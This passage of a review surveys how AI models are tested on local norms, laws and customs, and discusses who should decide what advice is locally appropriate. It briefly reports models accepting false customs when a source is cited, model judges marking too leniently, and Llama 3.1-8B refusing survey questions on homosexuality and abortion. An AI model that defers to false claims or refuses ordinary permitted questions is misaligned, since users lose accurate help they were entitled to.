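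The researchers trained the generator on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. They turned many of these into three scenarios each, in which someone was about to act, had followed the norm, or had broken it. The generator learned to state the same norm in all three. This was meant to teach it to distinguish what people do from what others expect of them.

The researchers tested the system on 483 SafeWorld queries, using Qwen3.5-4B to generate the answers. Coverage here is the percentage of answers that mention at least one expected norm, a looser standard than SafeWorld's. Faithfulness is again the share of an answer's norms that match the expected ones.

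| Help for Qwen3.5-4B | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| Norms retrieved by keyword from the training data | 50.9 | 30.8 |
| Its own training on local examples | 58.8 | 39.1 |
| Norms from an untrained 9B generator | 72.7 | 43.4 |
| Norms from an untrained 9B generator shown three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 |
| Norms from the trained 9B generator (NormCraft) | 76.8 | 53.2 |
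| Norms from Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3 | 49.4 |

Most of the improvement came from having a larger model write down the norms first. The untrained generator accounted for 20 of the 24 points that NormCraft gained in coverage. Training the generator added less than 3 points over showing it three examples. When two people rated answers to 50 of the queries, the generator with three examples scored 75 percent for coverage and NormCraft 73 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

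This result is encouraging for developers, since asking a capable model to list the relevant norms before answering requires no training. Retrieval did slightly worse than giving the model no help, but it could draw only on the norms in the training data, which often wouldn't have covered the query.

In this design, the second model has no good way to detect a wrong norm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrect norm can influence the answer and that the generator gives no reliable estimate of its confidence. CultureLens suggests that the second model would usually go along with the error. Developers could ask the generator to attach a warning when it is unsure, since expressions of doubt made the models tested in CultureLens much less likely to accept a false custom.

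### What larger models do

Most of these results come from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. NormCraft's generator improved coverage for all 14 models tested on SafeWorld, but the smallest generally gained most. On a set of multiple-choice social studies questions, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent with the generator. Opus 5.5's high coverage as a norm writer also suggests that current large models have learned many of the relevant customs, though it doesn't show that they would follow them unprompted in their own answers.

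There is some evidence that the gap between knowing and applying persists in larger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on most of CulShield's traps. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on Chinese court cases governed by the old law.

Resistance to false statements is harder to predict. In CultureLens, the largest model, Qwen, was the best at resisting a false custom when the prompt gave no source for it, and Arif and colleagues think that larger or proprietary models may resist more often. But when the prompt attributed the claim to a guide, Qwen gave the right advice in only 5 percent of cases, slightly less often than the two smaller models. None of these studies tested any of the leading models in use in December 2026 on a false custom with a cited source.

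## How geo-alignment is tested, and what the tests can show

Tests of how well AI systems follow local customs differ in what they count as a right answer, so the meaning of a good score depends on the test. CultureLens uses a published guide. Others use survey results, the judgements of individual people, or the answers of other models.

| Standard | Example | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
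|---|---|---|---|
| A documented fact or rule | WorldBench, SafeWorld | The answers match the record | Whether the record is current and complete |
| A population's survey answers | Tests based on the World Values Survey | The model can reproduce the spread of opinion | How it behaves in a conversation, and what conduct people expect |
| Individual people's judgements | The Indian health questions | Those people found the answers suitable | Whether their neighbours would agree, and whether the answers are true |
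| Other models | The study of vague regions by Karimi and colleagues | The models share a picture of a place | Whether the picture is right |

Documented answers are a suitable standard for testing a model on local facts and law, as survey results are for local values. Agreement between models is the weakest standard, but for some questions it is the only one researchers can get cheaply.

### Regions with no agreed boundary

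Because regions such as the Alps have no agreed boundary, Karimi and colleagues compared models with one another. They divided four study areas into 20 by 20 km squares and gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the coordinates of each square's centre. For the Alps, Kashmir and the Sahara, the models had to answer True or False when asked if the point was inside the region. For California, they had to choose between north and south. In a second prompt, the models had to rate from 0 to 1 how well the point fitted the region.

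To compare two True/False maps, the researchers used the Jaccard index:

J = squares that both models include / squares that at least one model includes

If one model includes 100 squares, another includes 120, and 80 of these are the same, then J is 80 divided by the 140 squares that at least one model includes, or 0.57. Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. For the 0-to-1 scores, the study used ordinary correlation to compare pairs of models, and Moran's I to measure how smoothly each model's scores varied from square to square.

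| Region | Squares | Jaccard index between models | Correlation between models | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1,674 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Alps | 7,946 | 0.53 to 0.60 | 0.82 to 0.86 | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| Kashmir | 1,822 | 0.23 to 0.64 | 0.14 to 0.47 | 0.33 to 0.90 |
| Sahara | 52,753 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The Sahara has only one Jaccard index because the researchers left out Gemini to save money.

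Karimi and colleagues explain the differences mainly by how much people have written about each region, and in Kashmir's case also by the competing political descriptions of it. This is plausible, but the Jaccard index also depends on a region's size and shape, which may explain some of California's lead over the Alps. Two models that each labelled a random half of California as northern would score about 0.33, whereas two that each picked a random tenth of the squares would score about 0.05. Small disagreements also lower the score more for narrow regions. If two models differ by one square on each side of a strip ten squares wide, the index is 10/12, or 0.83. If they differ by one row on a block thirty squares deep, it is 30/31, or 0.97.

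Kashmir's low scores may be partly due to its name, which can mean either the valley around Srinagar or the whole disputed territory. When one region lies inside another four times its size, J is 0.25 even if each model draws its region perfectly.

### Why agreement and smoothness aren't accuracy

Two models that learned from the same faulty source will give the same wrong answer. Karimi and colleagues noticed isolated squares near zero latitude and longitude, where faulty records tend to pile up in geographic databases. They suspect that models can inherit such errors.

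The models' answers could be compared with people's only for California, because researchers had already surveyed residents there about where the north ends and the south begins. Karimi and colleagues put the models' average next to the survey results on a map but didn't calculate how closely the two matched. They also think studies of this boundary were probably in the training data, which would make California an easy case.

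A model's scores can vary smoothly across a map and still be wrong. DeepSeek-V3's scores for Kashmir had a Moran's I of 0.90, the highest of the three models, yet Karimi and colleagues judged it unable to mark out the region. Gemini's scores were the patchiest, at 0.33, but its True/False map overlapped GPT-4o's far more than DeepSeek's did. Moran's I measures how similar neighbouring scores are, so it would hardly change if a model drew Kashmir perfectly but 200 km too far east.

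Every prompt was in English and used a single wording. Repeating some of them ten times gave almost identical results, but a question in Urdu or Arabic might produce a different map. To test geo-alignment in the broad sense, researchers would need to ask people who live in and around each region to mark squares on the same grid, then calculate the Jaccard index between their answers and the models'.

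### DiverValue-Bench and the people behind a country's score

*DiverValue-Bench* is built from the feedback of 1,396 individual users, born in 74 countries and regions, who had rated chatbots for an earlier project called PRISM. GPT-4o turned each user's feedback into high or low preferences for seven qualities: creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity, safety, personalisation and helpfulness. It then wrote questions for that user, giving each question one answer meant to suit them and one meant not to. In a blind check, people picked the intended answer in 97 percent of clear cases.

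The model being tested receives the user's profile and a question, and three judge models compare its reply with two prepared answers, one suitable and one unsuitable. The reply counts as aligned if at least two judges rate it clearly better than the unsuitable answer and about as good as the suitable one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 79 percent of the 23,763 questions and DeepSeek-V3 on 63 percent. The judges, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-1.5-Pro, were also among the models tested, but this can't explain why Claude came first, since Claude was not a judge.

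The differences between countries appear large. The five models scored 83 to 95 percent for users born in Portugal, but 6 to 28 percent for those born in Brazil, 0 to 6 percent for Honduras, and 0 to 44 percent for Kenya.

These low figures are probably weak evidence about countries. The percentages for the last three, such as 5.6, 27.8 and 44.4, match 1, 5 and 8 successes in 18 questions. The average user supplied 17 questions, so each of these countries may be represented by a single person. *DiverValue-Bench* warns that some countries have few users and that its scores don't describe national populations.

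The seven qualities also have little to do with place, so the benchmark measures personalisation more than geo-alignment. We can't learn about customs in Nairobi from a Kenyan's preference for creative answers. The benchmark counts a low rating for fluency as a low preference for it, although someone who doesn't care much about fluency may still not want a clumsy reply.

Its automatic scoring is moderately reliable. A person reviewed 200 cases and agreed with the automatic verdict in 86.5 percent of them. Most verdicts were "aligned", so many would have matched by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

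### A high average and a badly served region

National samples are weak, but overall averages can also mislead. In a test with 1,000 questions, 960 might concern nine well-documented countries and 40 a tenth. Suppose System A is right 95 percent of the time in the nine countries and 10 percent in the tenth, while System B is right 90 percent of the time everywhere. System A then has the higher overall score, 91.6 percent to 90.

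| Summary | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over questions | 91.6 | 90.0 |
| Average over countries | 86.5 | 90.0 |
| Lowest country | 10.0 | 90.0 |

A developer who looked only at the average over questions would choose System A, which is nearly useless in the tenth country. Counting each country equally reverses the ranking, but System A's average of 86.5 is still high enough to hide its failure in that country, which only the lowest score shows.

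The lowest score can also mislead, because chance produces low scores in small samples. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time in every country, and a test has 18 questions for each of 74 countries. The probability that at least one country scores 13 out of 18 or worse is about 88 percent. Evaluators should therefore report the number of questions behind each country's score, and retest the lowest-scoring countries with new questions before drawing conclusions.

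### GeoBS: measuring how unevenly errors are spread

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoBS*, offer a more general way to find uneven performance. It needs only a map of test locations and a record of whether the model was right at each one. Three of its five scores work as follows:

1. Draw a circle around a location and find the share of right and wrong answers inside it.
2. Divide the circle into patches, which can be squares, rings or wedges.
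3. Find the share of right and wrong answers in each patch.
4. Measure how far each patch differs from the whole circle with KL divergence, and average the results, weighted by the number of points in each patch.
5. Repeat for other circles and combine the results into one score.

For a single circle, the score is:

Σₖ (nₖ / n) × KL(H‖Hₖ)

Here H is the split between right and wrong answers in the whole circle, Hₖ is the split in patch k, n is the number of points in the circle, and nₖ is the number in patch k. Squares can show the scale at which errors cluster, rings can show whether performance changes with distance, and wedges can show whether it changes with direction.

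Suppose a model correctly classifies 160 of the 200 photos in a circle, with 95 of 100 right in the northern half and 65 of 100 in the southern half. The score is 0.5 × 0.140 + 0.5 × 0.054, or about 0.10. If we instead split the circle into eastern and western halves, with 80 right answers in each, the score is zero. Like any regional average, the score depends on how the circle is divided. A low score shows only that accuracy is similar across patches. A model that was right 20 percent of the time in every patch would also score zero.

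This happened in the tests, which used photos and satellite images. On one satellite collection, GPT-4o was right only 5.7 percent of the time, but its score with square patches was 3.8. CROMA, a specialised model, was right 52.7 percent of the time and scored 61.5. Wang and colleagues found no strong correlation between accuracy and these scores, and recommend reporting both.

The classification tests used circles with radii of about 60 to 320 km. A model that was uniformly worse across Africa than across Europe could still score well, because almost no circle would contain both continents. The researchers also left out circles in which the model was always right or always wrong, since these can make the calculation fail. An area where a model always fails could therefore be missing from the total. An evaluator could avoid both problems by treating the whole world as one area and each country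 as a patch, since the method allows any partition.

### Whether survey scores survive rewording

GeoBS is only as reliable as the verdicts it starts from, and verdicts about values often come from surveys. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) identifies three assumptions behind survey-based tests: that a score reflects the model rather than the test's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture.

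Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested the first assumption. They gave 12 models the ten survey questions that researchers use to place countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Each question came with 30 different introductions, which varied in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in how they described the respondent. The researchers also repeated one version ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question, they then calculated:

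noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across introductions) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 percent. For GPT-4o, it was above 1 on six of the ten questions. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B only 0.1 units.

The 42 percent figure needs careful reading because the ratio's denominator is the spread between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave much the same answer, the ratio would be high even if that answer clearly differed from Egypt's. Adding the two kinds of noise also gives a deliberately pessimistic total. Some of the instability is mild. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, but the standard deviation was only 1.2 on a ten-point scale.

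The broad finding that models lean Western still held. All ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map were in the half that represents self-expression values. The other two refused too many questions to be placed. One of them, Llama 3.1-8B, refused to answer questions about homosexuality or abortion. All the questions were in English, which may have contributed to the lean.

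A model's measured distance from public opinion also depends on technical settings. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four small models with survey data. On the scale used, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. Mistral's distance from American opinion was 0.022 when it reasoned first and the researcher sampled many replies. When the researcher took only its single most likely reply, the distance was 0.188, more than twice the gap between Germany and Iran.

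Even the closer match hid a difference in how opinions relate to one another. Among people, someone's view on religion helps predict their view on working mothers. Libovický compared these patterns and found that Mistral's were further from Americans' than any of the six countries' patterns were from one another. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) adds that models' answers are much more concentrated than people's, so a model can match a country's average without reflecting how much its people disagree.

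The human answers used for comparison can also change with the wording of a question. In a pilot for *LKValues* (2026), a project on Sri Lankan values, many people rated "political freedom" as not very important, but supported it more strongly when the question described a concrete situation. The term may have been unfamiliar to them.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that comparing models with survey statistics is the wrong way to assess cultural alignment. That is fair for customs, which these surveys barely cover, but too strong for values, where L is a spread of opinion. A survey score can support a broad claim, such as that a model's answers are closer to Sweden's than to Egypt's. It can support a ranking of two models that differ by a few hundredths only if the order stays the same across several wordings and settings.

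### Choosing an answer and producing one

Multiple-choice tests can also overstate how well models will perform for users. In CultureLens, models followed customs less often in free answers than when they chose between two options. The gap was far wider in a test of Igbo culture, from south-eastern Nigeria.

For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) built 296 questions from community sources, on subjects such as proverbs, funerals and the meaning of a kola nut that breaks into five parts. They asked eight models each question both with four answer options and as an open question. On a sample of 59 questions, asked in English, Igbo and a mixture of the two, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0 percent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 percent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, chose the right option 97.2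 percent of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 26.0 percent of the time.

The wrong options may have been too easy to eliminate. One wrong answer about a proverb on sharing said resources must be divided strictly equally "to promote absolute egalitarianism", which doesn't sound like a proverb. The low figures for free answers also come from only one expert's ratings. That expert gave each response the same score for accuracy as for cultural richness, which suggests the two weren't separate measurements. A second rater might have given higher scores, but probably not 85 points higher.

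The multiple-choice questions also could not test whether the models knew local differences within Igbo culture, because the right option was the same for Imo state and Ebonyi state. Telling the models to answer as someone from Imo or from Ebonyi changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points, but a model that knew the differences perfectly could have produced the same result.

### Models as judges of unfamiliar cultures

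Free answers are closer to real use, but someone has to mark them, and developers often use another model to do it. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the other models' answers. Its marks agreed closely with the human expert's on language quality (a kappa of 0.83) but hardly at all on cultural accuracy (below 0.12), where it was much too lenient. *DIWALI* (2025), a study of adapting texts for India, likewise found that model judges gave higher marks for cultural relevance than people did. A model without the relevant cultural knowledge, such as what a broken kola nut means, can't detect that a fluent explanation is invented. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) advises researchers to treat competence in a language and competence in a culture as separate.

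Newer models also miss many cultural errors. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 people from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh checked 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice for cultural and linguistic errors. In one story, the scent of jasmine made an Indonesian city seem pleasant, but Indonesians associate the scent with funerals. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at finding the errors, with an F1 score of 0.51, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.44. The models did best on spelling, grammar and plain factual mistakes, and worst on missing context, where the strongest models found only 19 to 31 percent of the errors.

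These scores don't show that people would do better. The annotators found an average of 2.3 errors per text, but the final list averages about seven because they also confirmed many errors that two models had flagged. A single local reader would probably miss most of the list too. *JuICE* gives no score for one person working alone, which would be the fairest comparison.

Judges do much better when they have something to compare an answer with. In CultureLens, the judges could read the documented custom, and they mostly agreed with people. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter, so Arif and colleagues may have slightly understated how often models followed customs. In *CURE* (2025), an automatic judge's scores correlated with trained annotators' scores at 0.72 to 0.81. The largest group of serious disagreements, 38 percent, involved distinctions between subgroups within a culture.

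A model can check whether advice matches a written description of a local custom, but it shouldn't supply that description. For a test in Kano, residents would supply the description, a model could mark most of the answers, and residents would recheck a sample.

### A test with four parts

A full test of geo-alignment would need to cover facts, law, customs and unnecessary localisation together, since a system can do well on one and badly on another. SafeWorld comes closest of the existing tests because it covers law and customs and includes queries that need only a plain answer. The table outlines a broader test.

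| Part | Example request | Standard | Errors to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How far is Jackson from Memphis? | A map database | Wrong figures, with refusals counted separately |
| Law | How much pseudoephedrine can I buy this month? | The statute in force on a stated date | Another state's rule, an old rule, a missing limit |
| Customs | Should my guests take off their shoes? | What a random sample of residents say that others expect | Ignored customs, invented customs, needless warnings |
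| Unneeded localisation | Write a birthday poem | The same request without a location | Place names or stereotypes that the user didn't ask for |

Each request would appear in three versions, two naming different places and one naming none. Changing Portland to Jackson should change an answer about the monthly limit on pseudoephedrine, but not a poem. If the question about the limit names no place, the answer shouldn't assume one.

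*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models with 100 prompts that demand a choice between people, teams or companies from different countries but give no reason to prefer one. A model scores better the less often it chooses. GPT-3.5 chose 95 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the same method would work on current ones.

Tests on disputed territories would need open questions, and tests of values would need surveys of residents. Evaluators should report separate scores for facts, rules and values in each place, because good answers about geography could offset bad legal advice in a single total.

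With 100 questions per part, a score of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Testing four parts in 50 places, with each question asked in three wordings, would require 60,000 answers from each model. That is feasible, since Karimi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 two prompts for each of the Sahara's 52,753 squares. It would be harder to find enough residents in all 50 places to say what their neighbours expect, and to go back to them as customs change.

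## Who decides what is locally appropriate

Surveying a random sample of Kano's residents can show what people there expect of one another, but somebody still has to decide whether a chatbot should follow those expectations. That decision hardly matters for a custom like taking off shoes at the door, but it does for laws and customs that hurt the people they apply to.

Uganda's 2023 Anti-Homosexuality Act set a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for sex between people of the same sex and made "promoting" homosexuality a crime. Suppose a man in Kampala tells a chatbot that he has fallen in love with another man and asks how they can meet safely.

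In a hypothetical farming district, most people expect a widow to hand her late husband's land to his brothers. National law lets her keep it, and many of the district's widows want to. One of them asks a chatbot what to do.

### Five possible authorities

The table shows what the chatbot would do if one authority had the last word.

| Who decides | The man in Kampala | The widow |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Tell him to end the relationship | Tell her she can keep the land |
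| The local majority | Tell him to end the relationship | Tell her to hand it over |
| The user | Help the two men meet safely | Help her do what she chooses |
| The developer | Whatever its worldwide policy requires | Whatever its worldwide policy requires |
| Human rights | Help the two men stay safe | Help her keep the land if she wants it |

The state has its best claim to decide when people elect the legislature freely. People who disagree about how to live need some way to agree on common rules, and Ugandans can't vote out the board of an American company. A developer that defies a government may also get its local staff arrested. But elections don't protect a minority from the majority, and many governments never hold free ones. A law about what people may do also doesn't settle what a chatbot should tell them. The man in Kampala needs to know about the life sentence because it affects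 what is safe for him to do, and the chatbot can tell him about it without helping to enforce it.

Residents live with a custom's consequences and often know things about it that outsiders don't. In the widow's district, the brothers who take the land might also have a duty to feed her and her children. A chatbot that told her to keep the land without mentioning this duty could leave her worse off. But the widow is a resident too, and if "the community" means the majority, or the elders who speak for it, she has no say in a custom that takes away her farm.

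Individual users know their own circumstances and usually bear the risk of following the advice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) supports this view with the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, which the model should write without first asking the user to justify the business. But a user could also be one of the widow's brothers-in-law asking how to pressure her into signing the land over, and his right to run his own life doesn't give him authority over hers.

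A single worldwide policy is predictable, and if the developer publishes it, anyone can read and criticise it. It also gives the company a reason to refuse when a government demands a special version. OpenAI argues that public rules help people tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or intended. The weakness is that OpenAI's own staff write and approve the rules, though the company takes public feedback into account. Any employee can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and people from several departments approve the result.

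OpenAI is aware of this problem and trains its models to follow a ranked set of instructions. A model that obeyed only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society would, it says, leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Yet leaving most choices to the user is also a moral position, and the widow's neighbours might well reject it.

Human rights are most convincing as a minimum standard, because they leave most customs alone, such as when to open a birthday present. Governments have also agreed to them, which no developer can say of its own policy. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, includes rights to property and to equality before the law, so it supports the widow's case.

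The declaration doesn't mention sexual orientation. But in 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a later treaty on civil and political rights, decided in *Toonen v. Australia* that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated the right to privacy. Uganda joined the same treaty in 1995, but its Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2023 Act in 2024. So a developer that relies on human rights still has to choose whose interpretation to follow.

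### From "people here do this" to "the system should support this"

Surveys and community projects produce statements such as "Most people in this district expect widows to give up the land." Such statements alone don't imply anything about what a chatbot should advise. David Hume made the general point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that you can't draw a conclusion about what ought to be from premises about what is, unless you add a different kind of premise.

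The extra premise is easy to miss when everybody accepts it. We go straight from "hosts here expect shoes off" to "tell the visitor to take them off" because we assume that guests should respect their hosts' wishes when doing so is little trouble. The custom about land needs a different premise, since giving up a farm is a great loss to the widow.

Moral relativism, the view that the right thing to do in a place is whatever people there approve of, would cover every case but has awkward results. A widow who calls the custom unjust would be mistaken until most of her neighbours agreed with her, and correct from then on. Relativists also have to say which group's approval counts. The widow's district approves of the custom but her country's law doesn't, and relativism gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Its appeal is still understandable, given how often colonial governments suppressed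 local customs because they thought their own were superior.

Relativism doesn't support tolerance. Bernard Williams argued in *Morality* (1972) that people who conclude from relativism that it is wrong to interfere with other societies are using "wrong" in a universal sense, which relativism rules out. If the developer's society approved of spreading its values abroad, a consistent relativist couldn't object. A more careful relativist might claim only that no moral standard is valid for everyone. That would weaken the case for a worldwide policy, but it wouldn't strengthen the case for following the local majority.

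Pluralists can defend local customs without relativism. They hold that many ways to live are good, though not all, and that outsiders often misjudge which ones are. If people are content with a custom they follow, that is some evidence that it serves them. They also have a fair claim to run their shared life without correction from a foreign company. This is the kind of premise Hume's argument requires, and most people would accept some version of it.

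But it supports a custom only as far as the people who lose by the custom accept it. The premise is strong for the colour of a wedding dress, where a dissenter loses little, but weak for the land, because the people who approve of the custom are mostly not the ones who lose a farm. In Kampala the disagreement is more fundamental, because many Ugandans would reply that sexual morality is part of their shared life. A pluralist who wants to protect the two men then has to rely on their right to privacy, since respect for local differences won't protect them.

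A chatbot that followed this reasoning would tell the widow what the custom is, what she might lose by breaking it and what national law allows, then help with whatever she chose. It would warn the man about the law and help him stay safe. The formal definition of geo-alignment doesn't require these answers, since L could record just the majority's view.

### Indigenous claims over data and representation

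Some communities want control over what a system does with their knowledge, even when its answers are accurate. Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises these peoples' right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. First Nations in Canada apply the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) to data about them. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). These were partly a response to the open-data movement, which encourages sharing but pays little attention to who holds power over the data.

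These claims don't fit neatly into geo-alignment, which adjusts an answer to the place concerned. Suppose a community restricts knowledge of a ceremony to people who have gone through it. A chatbot that accurately described the ceremony to a user in Berlin would violate the restriction, even if it had identified the user's location correctly. The community would have to be able to refuse the use of its knowledge, which is practical only with some methods. A developer can delete a document from a retrieval database in minutes, but it is hard to remove the same knowledge from a model that has already trained on it.

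Collective control also brings back the question of who speaks for the collective. If the widow's district had a veto over data about itself, its elders could withhold the widows' objections as well as sacred material. Article 44 of the UN declaration partly addresses this problem by guaranteeing the declaration's rights equally to Indigenous men and women. A claim to keep a ceremony private is therefore easier to accept than a claim to keep members' complaints out of a dataset.

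### Censorship and exported values

Governments can present censorship as local adaptation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that incites people to subvert state power or that undermines national unity. The same article also required providers to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, religious belief and sex. A developer can't accept or reject these rules as a whole, because they protect both minorities and the government.

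Janowicz and colleagues are right that only a fine line separates sensitivity to context from censorship, but some cases are clear. Adding Oregon's limits to an answer about cold medicine gives residents information they can use. If a system removes any mention of a banned political party, its users lose information and may never know it was removed. So it makes sense to ask whether a change adds or removes information, and whether users can see that it happened.

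Censorship can also distort the evidence about what local people value. Where criticizing the government is dangerous, many people will hide their opinions from survey interviewers. A model that matched the survey answers perfectly would then repeat the official view as if it were the public's.

Refusing every local adaptation isn't neutral either. Janowicz and colleagues point out that a system must choose among several ways of representing things such as poverty or a forest, so its answers will suit some parts of society better than others. They also cite Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of Black, Asian and female German soldiers from the Nazi period, probably because its developers had over-corrected for a lack of diversity. Many Americans would welcome such diversity in a picture of company directors, but here it misrepresented German history. A model can also favour some values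 without making an obvious error that users would notice. Nguyen and Ahmad found that every model they could place on the cultural map leaned towards self-expression values.

Critics have made the same complaint about human rights. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association asked how the planned Universal Declaration of Human Rights could avoid expressing only the values of Western Europe and America. The UN General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948, with 48 countries in favour, none against and eight abstaining. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

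This history weakens the claim to universality but doesn't refute it. The drafters included P. C. Chang from China and Charles Malik from Lebanon, and Hansa Mehta from India helped change "all men" to "all human beings" in the first article. In 1993, 171 countries reaffirmed the declaration in Vienna, and the anthropologists' association itself endorsed human rights in 1999. A government can endorse the declaration without its people's consent. But the people with most reason to appeal to a right are often those whose government or neighbours mistreat them, so a majority's indifference to the right is little evidence of whether those people want it.

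### What developers have promised

OpenAI set out its policy on localisation in February 2026. Its first example was uncontroversial: a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. The planned version for the United Arab Emirates, with content restrictions based on Emirati law, will be a much harder test of the policy. OpenAI presents localisation as something governments have asked for, and runs it through its OpenAI for Countries programme. This gives states a direct way to ask for changes that individual residents don't have.

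The policy builds on the clause in the October 2025 *Model Spec* that lets localisation override higher principles only to comply with the law. OpenAI placed its ban on hateful content about protected groups at the highest level, called root, and listed sexual orientation as a protected characteristic. A Ugandan edition of ChatGPT therefore couldn't insult gay users on the grounds that most Ugandans disapproved of them.

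The clause covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages other organisations that build on its models to follow it, but doesn't require them to, so a ministry could build a chatbot that ignored the clause. The ministry would still have to respect the company's "red lines", which apply to all uses and forbid persecution, mass surveillance and large-scale exclusion. A tool that helped police find gay people would clearly cross these lines, but a school chatbot that avoided the subject of homosexuality might not.

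The other limit is the exception for legal compliance, which applies in the very cases where the law itself is the problem. OpenAI has promised that when the law makes it omit something, ChatGPT will tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, and will identify any information it has added. The promise is valuable because users who know that something is missing can look for it elsewhere, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI would do if a government banned the notice too.

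The clause appears to have survived the October 2026 rewrite of the *Model Spec*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reported that the red-line principles, which contain the clause, had not changed.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version of the Model Spec adds a default of following relevant social norms, though somebody must still judge which norms are "relevant". The default partly revives an idea from the first version, published in 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented that version, listed respect for social norms and applicable law under the aim of reflecting well on OpenAI. A later version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, put more emphasis on intellectual freedom. The 2026 version treats social norms as part of care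 for the people whom the model's actions affect. That is a better reason than protecting the company's reputation, which would usually favour the majority, because care for those affected must also include people outside the majority.

Other rules in the new version limit how much a model can assume about a user from their surroundings. Newsroom America reports that users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should otherwise stay objective and not guess which view they want to hear. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from a German site for IT professionals, adds that preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. Once the man in Kampala has explained what he wants, the model shouldn't override it with a guess based on what most Ugandans think.

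The treatment of law is less reassuring. Mowshowitz notes that the description of root-level rules now emphasizes not violating applicable laws more and preventing physical harm less, and thinks this is a change for the worse. For the man in Kampala, a lot would depend on which country's law "applies" when a user in Uganda talks to a model run by a company in California. OpenAI says, as it did with earlier versions, that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

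Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to act, where feasible, in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October update may have widened the difference. Outsiders can check a localised ChatGPT against a ranked list of principles more easily than they can judge whether Claude showed good character. But no list will cover every district's inheritance customs, and for those it omits, both companies depend on the model's judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models that can exercise good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

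### Whether models keep to a human rights minimum

A written commitment to human rights is of little use if the model's support for those rights changes with the language of the question. Samway, Takagi and colleagues tested this in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), using 24 articles of the Universal Declaration, from the ban on slavery to the right to take part in cultural life.

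GPT-4.1 wrote six scenarios for each article in which a government limited the right. The limit was either slight or severe, and the government imposed it in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. The researchers used Google Translate to put the resulting 144 scenarios into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu, for a total of 1,152 with the English originals. Eleven models from American, Chinese and French companies responded to each one in a paragraph, and GPT-4.1 scored the paragraphs from 1 (strongly rejects the government's action) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

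Most models endorsed the limits more in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. The largest difference was in GPT-3.5, which averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. In Zulu, the averages ranged from 1.74 for Claude to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Declaring an emergency generally increased models' endorsement of severe limits, and natural disasters had a larger effect than civil unrest.

All the models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones (p < 0.001). However, the rights they were most willing to see limited included not just education but also property and freedom of movement, which Samway and colleagues class as political and civil. Models best protected the rights not to be tortured, to be presumed innocent and to have equal recognition before the law.

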